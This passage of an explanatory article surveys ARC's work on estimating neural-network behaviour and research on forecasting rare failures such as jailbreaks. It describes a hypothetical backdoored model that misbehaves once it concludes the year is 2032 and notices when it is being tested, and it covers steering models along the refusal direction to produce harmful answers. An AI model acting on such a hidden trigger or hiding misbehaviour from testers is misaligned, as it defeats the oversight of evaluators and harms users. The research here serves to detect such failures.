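Winer acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can prove or refute the principle as ARC states it. ARC replies that its opinions about particular cases are firm enough to guide its research. Other researchers can check an estimator's error and running time, but they may disagree about whether it counts as mechanistic.

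### Why advice might be enough

Sampling can detect an effect even when its cause is unknown. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, although an estimate that treats its gates as independent gives 50 per cent. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap this large must have a cause, and that the advice can point to it.

One possible cause is that different gates use the same input. The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 on an eighth of its inputs, but treating the two brackets as independent gives a sixteenth. The advice only has to include the fact that x₂ appears twice.

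The gap could also be an accident. Perhaps only ten of the 100 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The advice can then be a list of those ten bits, and the estimator runs the circuit on each combination. If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator can assume that half of the remaining combinations give 1. When the outputs are like independent coin tosses, this estimate has a quarter of the expected squared error of sampling with 512 runs. Because the advantage in such cases is modest, ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

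### Random contexts and training records

The first version of the principle has the loophole mentioned in the first section, that the advice could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. For a chess-playing network, c could be a starting position and x the random choices made during the game. The advice has to be fixed before anyone picks the context, and the condition on the error becomes

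average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − mean over x of M(θ, c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x

If the context has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, too many to list in advice about as long as the weights. The condition applies only on average because a particular context could encode an extremely difficult program, and the advice can't include an explanation of a program chosen later.

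This version requires only that good advice exist, while ARC's "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. Let T be a training procedure that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). For every T, there should be an explaining procedure E that turns the same seed into advice E(s), taking at most a constant factor more time than T. The error condition now averages over seeds as well as contexts. Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training and build up the advice as the weights change. If E takes as much computation as T, the total computation needed to produce the network doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

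Following the training matters because some facts about a network can't be explained from its final weights. Suppose T generates a million networks whose outputs on 1,024 relevant cases are like coin tosses, and keeps the one with the highest average. That average will be about 58 per cent, purely from selection. E can report that T selected the network this way but can't prove it from the weights, so the estimator has to accept the report without checking it. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the principle requires accuracy only on average over training runs.

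The form this advice would take for a large network is less clear. ARC currently guesses that it should be a kind of compression. If a pattern in the weights makes an estimator wrong, the same pattern should allow a shorter description of the weights. Once no efficient compression remains, an estimator designed for random weights might work. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned from games against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights, but doing so means repeating the training. He suggests that the advice might also need longer programs that take less time to run.

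### The no-coincidence principle

ARC bases its belief that good advice exists on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't prove it. A trained network's low loss would also be an outrageous coincidence if its weights were random, so ARC expects it to have an explanation too.

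Eric Neyman turned a version of this idea into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which take 3n bits, return 3n bits, and give a different output for every input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of the possible strings, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits never give such an output. For example, a circuit that flips every bit never does, because it turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

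The conjecture is that a verifier running in polynomial time can recognise every explanation of this kind. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length must make the verifier accept, while for 99 per cent of random circuits it must reject whatever advice it is given. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Allowing the verifier to accept some of those circuits by mistake makes the conjecture much weaker.

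Neyman first considered circuits that always output 1, but a verifier could test those on a few random inputs without any advice. The reversible version prevents this because finding an exception in a typical random circuit by trial and error takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts when n = 100.

The conjecture remains unproved, though an analogous statement about graphs with far too many triangles has been proved. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing the circuits with wide random networks. They found that such a network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent only if its activation function has a mean of zero on Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets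 this condition, but the ordinary ReLU does not. The outputs of a ReLU network are correlated even when the network is random, so a striking pattern in them is weaker evidence of hidden structure.

Even if the conjecture is true, it shows only that advice exists for one property of one kind of circuit. It doesn't provide a way to find the advice or estimate a network's average. ARC says a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

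### From random to partly trained

ARC has tested the matching sampling principle on simpler problems. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction has a non-negative dot product with each of k given vectors. For two perpendicular vectors in a plane, this probability is a quarter. In general, it equals the probability that a ReLU layer whose weights are the negated vectors outputs only zeros.

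ARC's method starts with the constant polynomial 1. For each vector in turn, it multiplies the current polynomial by a function that is 1 where the vector's condition holds and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of low degree, d. The estimate is the average of the final polynomial. To compete with sampling, d has to be the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε², where n is the dimension of the vectors and ε is the tolerance. With 100 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.01, a quadratic is enough. The method matches sampling for random vectors, but ARC has no solution for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm.

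A case closer to a trained network has one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and training sets only the output weights. The output weights determine which terms cancel in the network's Hermite polynomial expansion. In the two-neuron network, output weights of 1 and 1 give |x₁ − x₂|, which has no linear term when expanded around x₁ − x₂ = 0. With weights of 1 and −1, the same neurons give x₁ − x₂, which has only a linear term. In a wide layer, the right output weights could cancel several low-degree terms and leave mostly high-degree ones. The largest cumulants might then be of high order, so ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work.

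The explaining procedure approximates the sum that enters the output neuron by a polynomial in the network's inputs and supplies the coefficients as advice. For ten inputs, a full table of fourth-degree coefficients has 10,000 entries, so it can fit into the advice if the hidden layer has at least that many neurons. Each coefficient is a sum with one term for each hidden neuron, equal to that neuron's output weight times a number that depends only on the first layer. The procedure can therefore update the coefficients when a training step changes an output weight.

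The remaining problem is to turn the coefficients into an estimate of the network's mean output, which requires approximating an infinite sum. In November 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was far larger than the input, but was still looking for a faster method for less extreme cases. Even a complete solution would cover only a small class of networks, because ordinary training changes every layer.

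### Can anyone find the advice?

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined several obstacles to this plan in a series of posts that ARC features on its blog. A central worry is that explanations might exist but take far too much computation to find.

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early case for optimism from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares searching for an explanation with searching for the network itself. If an explanation has no more adjustable numbers than the network, finding it by random search should take no longer than finding the network's weights that way. The same might hold step by step, if each small change to the weights needs only a small change to the explanation. ARC finds it plausible that this would carry over to gradient descent, the usual training method.

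But an explanation can be much larger than what it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, while a regularity in its behaviour might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that such a pattern can have a large effect only if it arises often enough from random starting cells, in which case searching through as many random cells as the simulation uses should find it. This answers the objection in that example, but ARC has no general proof that finding an explanation is about as easy as finding and running the network.

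Paul Christiano, who became ARC's executive director again in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. His main evidence is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. He hopes that gradient descent, which finds much more complex patterns, can also find their explanations. The analogy is suggestive, but mathematicians choose their problems and sometimes take centuries to solve them, whereas an explaining procedure would have to keep pace with every training run.

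### Obfuscated weights

Cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt that advice can come from finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to rewrite programs so that, if two programs have the same size and behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. A network can carry out a rewritten program, so someone could build a network whose weights hide its algorithm even from an expert with a great deal of computing power.

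This is why ARC wants to monitor training. If a training procedure first finds an ordinary program and then obfuscates it, an explaining procedure that follows every step has access to the program before it is obfuscated. Winer believes this monitoring is necessary for estimates that remain reliable even when a network's structure is hard to find from its weights. Ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate, so the networks it produces may be easier to explain than the worst case, but nobody has shown how much easier.

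The plan therefore requires access from the start of training. It can't work in the same way for a network that someone downloads, or for a new model that a company built from an older one whose training nobody monitored. Using the plan in those cases might require training a new model from the beginning.

### Inputs without a formula

The examples so far use inputs with a known distribution, such as random bits or a standard Gaussian, but no formula describes the questions people ask a chatbot. Winer accepts that the only way to learn how often people ask for homework help is to observe them. He thinks this is safe because, apart from deliberately planted data, the world that produces the questions hasn't been optimised to deceive anyone, whereas training might produce a network that deceives people. ARC would learn about the inputs from examples but still analyse the network mechanistically.

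Fitting a model of the inputs to examples and calculating the network's average output from it can be more accurate than running the network on each example. Suppose the inputs to a single ReLU neuron come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0. Averaging the neuron's outputs on N examples estimates its average output with a squared error of about 0.34/N. Estimating the mean of the inputs from the same examples and using it to calculate the average output reduces the error to about 0.25/N. This improvement depends on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian. If the inputs were conversations, ARC would need a learned model of them, and an error in that model could make the estimate wrong however well ARC understood the network.

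Deciding which facts ARC may simply learn from data is also hard. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the model explains why Obama became president. But if the advice could also include, as a fact about the data, that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, ARC would be assuming what it wants to check. ARC therefore prefers simple facts. The link between the two names is simple, while a rule that predicts when the model will behave well may be almost as complicated as the model.

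ARC once considered also taking some results of computation as given, such as how much a queen is worth in chess. It now wants to learn only facts about the inputs from data, and to explain everything that follows from computation alone. This makes the boundary between what is learned and what is explained clearer, but the task is more ambitious. According to Christiano, an explanation of a chess program should let us predict how often it beats a given opponent from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. He expects its mechanism to be as hard to explain as a language model's, although its inputs are easier to describe.

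### Progress and odds

ARC's plan for a powerful AI would combine these pieces. An explaining procedure would monitor training and produce advice, which an estimator would use to calculate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. Further training would then reduce that quantity. In June 2026 Winer admitted that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it. He wrote that good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge success, and that continued failure to find any would be a huge red flag.

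Christiano confirmed in August that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a major milestone. One reader replied that a private tool had already calculated the accuracy of the AlgZoo network with 432 weights as 95.3019 per cent, which matched the sampled figure in every digit. Sampling would need well over 100 billion runs to make the last digit reliable. Unless the reader used that many, the match suggests that the tool analysed the errors in the same sample instead of making an independent estimate.

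As of 12 November 2026, the Alignment Research Center's blog had no post newer than Winer's, and so no later result on trained networks. The strongest evidence for the approach is therefore still its success on random networks, which need no advice.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. These goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the chance of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower that risk from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months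 of his August announcement.

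## Can the probability of a rare failure be estimated before it is seen?

Of the averages ARC wants to calculate, it most wants the probability of a rare failure, because testing can hardly measure it. Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion. A developer who tests it on 100,000 random inputs has a one in 10,000 chance of seeing the failure. If the model then handles a billion requests a day, it will fail about once a day. Testers would need about three billion runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure, and about 100 billion to measure its probability to within ten per cent.

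If a network runs 100,000 times without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about three in 100,000. A rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 30,000 failures in a day of a billion runs.

A failure may also be much more common in use than in testing, because users ask different questions or someone finds an input that causes it and repeats it. Hilton describes a harder, hypothetical case, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would miss this failure, however many were run. Testers could change the dates on the news articles they give the model, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit and realise that it is being tested.

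Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest looking for such failures with a very broad distribution of inputs, one that gives at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive in use. A good estimator could then detect the failure without anyone writing a convincing test. The definition of failure would have to be strict enough that the model wouldn't satisfy it by accident on a meaningless input.

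### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. A program checks a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

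A million runs produce only about one success per condition, so this estimate is very rough. With 300 million runs, the typical error would be about 17 per cent.

This shortcut of multiplying the three probabilities works only if the conditions are independent. If the same cue makes all three hold, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Measuring the conditions separately would not reveal the link, so the evidence for independence has to come from the network's structure.

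### Importance sampling

Wu and Hilton compared several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or random pieces of Python code, with each token drawn independently. They counted it as a failure when the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token from a vocabulary of 48,262.

To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimator about 65,000 runs. With that few runs, ordinary sampling usually gives an estimate of zero.

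Importance sampling draws the inputs from a different distribution, in which the failure is more common, and corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, a failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimate = average of p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the model fails on x, otherwise 0)

For example, suppose a model fails whenever the input contains a certain word, and one input in a million contains it. If one input in ten contains the word under the new distribution, each failure is weighted by 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. About 100 of 1,000 runs will fail, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.00001/1,000, which is the correct rate of one in a million. The typical error is about ten per cent, and ordinary sampling would need 100 million runs to match it.

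The difficulty is finding a suitable distribution without knowing the word. Wu and Hilton tried two methods, both of which use gradients to estimate how much each possible change of token would raise the target token's score. The first keeps the tokens independent and multiplies the probability of each by e^(s/T), where s is its average effect on the score and T is an adjustable constant. The second takes a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high score. It can find tokens that matter only in combination, such as two identical tokens at the end.

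### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a failure without needing an input that causes it. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the results and calculates how often that distribution would produce the failure. The simplest version subtracts the highest score from the target token's score and treats the difference as Gaussian. If the difference has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, the target token has the highest score only when the difference reaches zero, which is five standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about three in ten million.

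A better version takes the activations just before the model computes its scores and splits them into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. Part a lies along a single direction that is especially important for the target token, and b is everything else. The method pairs each run's a with every run's b. In a simplified example, the target gets the top score when a + b is more than 5, and two runs give (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both runs fall short, but the first run's a and the second run's b add up to 6. One of the four combinations is more than 5, so the estimated probability is a quarter.

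A set of 65,000 runs gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the values makes it possible to count the successes without checking each combination. If both parts contribute equally, the method needs only about 1/√p runs to detect an event of probability p, or about 32,000 runs for a one-in-a-billion event. But the estimate is reliable only if a and b are independent, not just uncorrelated.

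The table gives Wu and Hilton's average scores, where lower is better. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the score is r − ln r − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
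| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, but it wasn't precise. By another measure, the random walk's estimates for the four-layer model were typically off by a factor of about five, compared with 14 for the best constant guess. The recombination method improved with many more runs, but it levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling because a and b weren't independent enough.

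The winning method still runs the model tens of thousands of times for each target token, and it returns zero unless it finds an input that causes the failure. Red-teamers do the same search when they look for inputs that make a model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives an example where this search is computationally infeasible, as it sometimes is. A model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and the search is for an input that produces a particular output. Treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ without any search.

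Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to training on the failing inputs that the sampling finds, which developers already do and call adversarial training. Training to lower an estimate based on activations might also prevent failures that nobody has found an example of.

### Does importance sampling really win?

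Wu and Hilton's ranking depends partly on a correction. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would give an infinite score, so they first fitted a correction to each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the uncorrected estimates for the same three models, using a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tended to give estimates that were too high.

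They also introduced a method that breaks a tiny probability into a series of larger ones. It draws activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary runs and keeps those in which the target token's score is closest to the top score. It then copies these and changes the copies at random, without letting the gap between the two scores exceed the current cut-off, and repeats the process with a stricter cut-off. If half are kept each round, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion.

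When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The methods that use activations therefore look stronger without the adjustment than they did in the original comparison. But some of the activations these methods consider may not correspond to any real text, and Parulekar and Liu didn't test larger models. The rarest "true" probabilities are also uncertain by about half, because a one-in-a-billion token appeared only about four times in the reference runs.

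### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues also tested third-order cumulant propagation, the layer-by-layer calculation described earlier, on rare events in random networks of width 256. The networks had three ReLU layers, followed by a layer where a neuron outputs 1 if its incoming sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean output is the probability that the sum is above 3.

The calculation took about as many FLOPs as N = 5,695 runs. For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about two in a million, its relative error was under 30 per cent. Sampling would need about six million runs to be as accurate. The calculation did better than sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or about two in 100 million.

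This is strong evidence that a calculation can estimate the probability of events far too rare for sampling to find with the same amount of compute. But the events were large values in random networks, which have no triggers created by training.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent each of 313 harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times. When a Llama model with 8 billion weights always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it sampled its tokens at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

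Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities with fewer runs by applying importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its activations along the direction that controls refusal. They then sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

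They also found that rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the riskiest of 25 paraphrases, it was 19 per cent. 10,000 runs are too few to check the first figure, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produce harmful answers far more often.

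In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri create a series of models between an unsafe model and the original, safe one by mixing the two models' scores at every token. The weight α runs from 0 for the unsafe model to 1 for the original. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If the rate is 10 per cent at α = 0.5 and 1 per cent at α = 0.6, extending the line gives an estimate of one in a million for the original model.

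For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, this method matched ordinary sampling at identifying the prompts with rare failures, with up to 30 times fewer runs. It also beat importance sampling, though the comparison did not include the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

### Extreme-value forecasts

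A method for getting past a model's safety training may fail thousands of times in testing and then work after a million attempts in use, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* points out. Jones and colleagues try to forecast this from the riskiest queries in a small test. They measure the probability p that each query produces the harmful behaviour and convert it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

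Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

On this line, the logarithm of p for the riskiest query shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so it should shrink to −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000, which makes p about 1.7 per cent.

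In their main tests, they asked two Claude models, and the versions of those models from before safety training, for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

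In most of these tests, the harmful behaviour was producing one exact sentence. In a smaller test that used full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its runs about three-quarters of the time.

The method assumes that the trend among the riskiest test queries continues smoothly and that later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens if the distribution changes. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion requests would be a millionfold increase. Angell and colleagues also made accurate extreme-value forecasts from their own estimates, but only for a set of queries about 2.3 times as large as the test set.

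### A trigger that no test contains

None of the methods that worked on language models would reliably detect the failure in Hilton's example if no test input led the model to represent the year as 2032. An extreme-value forecast would use only scores from normal behaviour, and the trend in those scores would be unrelated to the trigger. Importance sampling would have to find an input that activated the trigger, and gradients might not help, because a ReLU neuron that is off has a gradient of zero. Activation extrapolation could fail for a similar reason: if the neuron that detects the date is off in every run, the fitted distribution gives it no chance of being on.

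A calculation from the weights might do better. Hilton imagines a model in which three neurons each detect one detail of the situation, and the failure happens if all three are active. An estimator that found this structure could calculate the probability without an input that activates all three. Testers would still need a distribution of inputs that includes the trigger, but they could randomise details they can't make convincing, such as the name of the president. This is the main argument for calculating from the structure, but nobody has yet done it for a trained language model. A proof over all inputs would also rule out the trigger, but such proofs are even less feasible for large models.

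Every approach also needs a way to decide which outputs count as failures. Angell and colleagues use another language model as the judge, but warn that a sufficiently capable model could produce harmful outputs that the judge doesn't detect.

It is unclear whether any developer relies on such estimates today. Jones's team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested Anthropic's own models. They present the forecasts as something developers could use before a release or to monitor a model in use, but don't describe a decision that depended on one. Angell and colleagues propose their method as an addition to safety testing. They tried it only on fairly small open models that answer without a long chain of thought, and it requires access to the model's weights.
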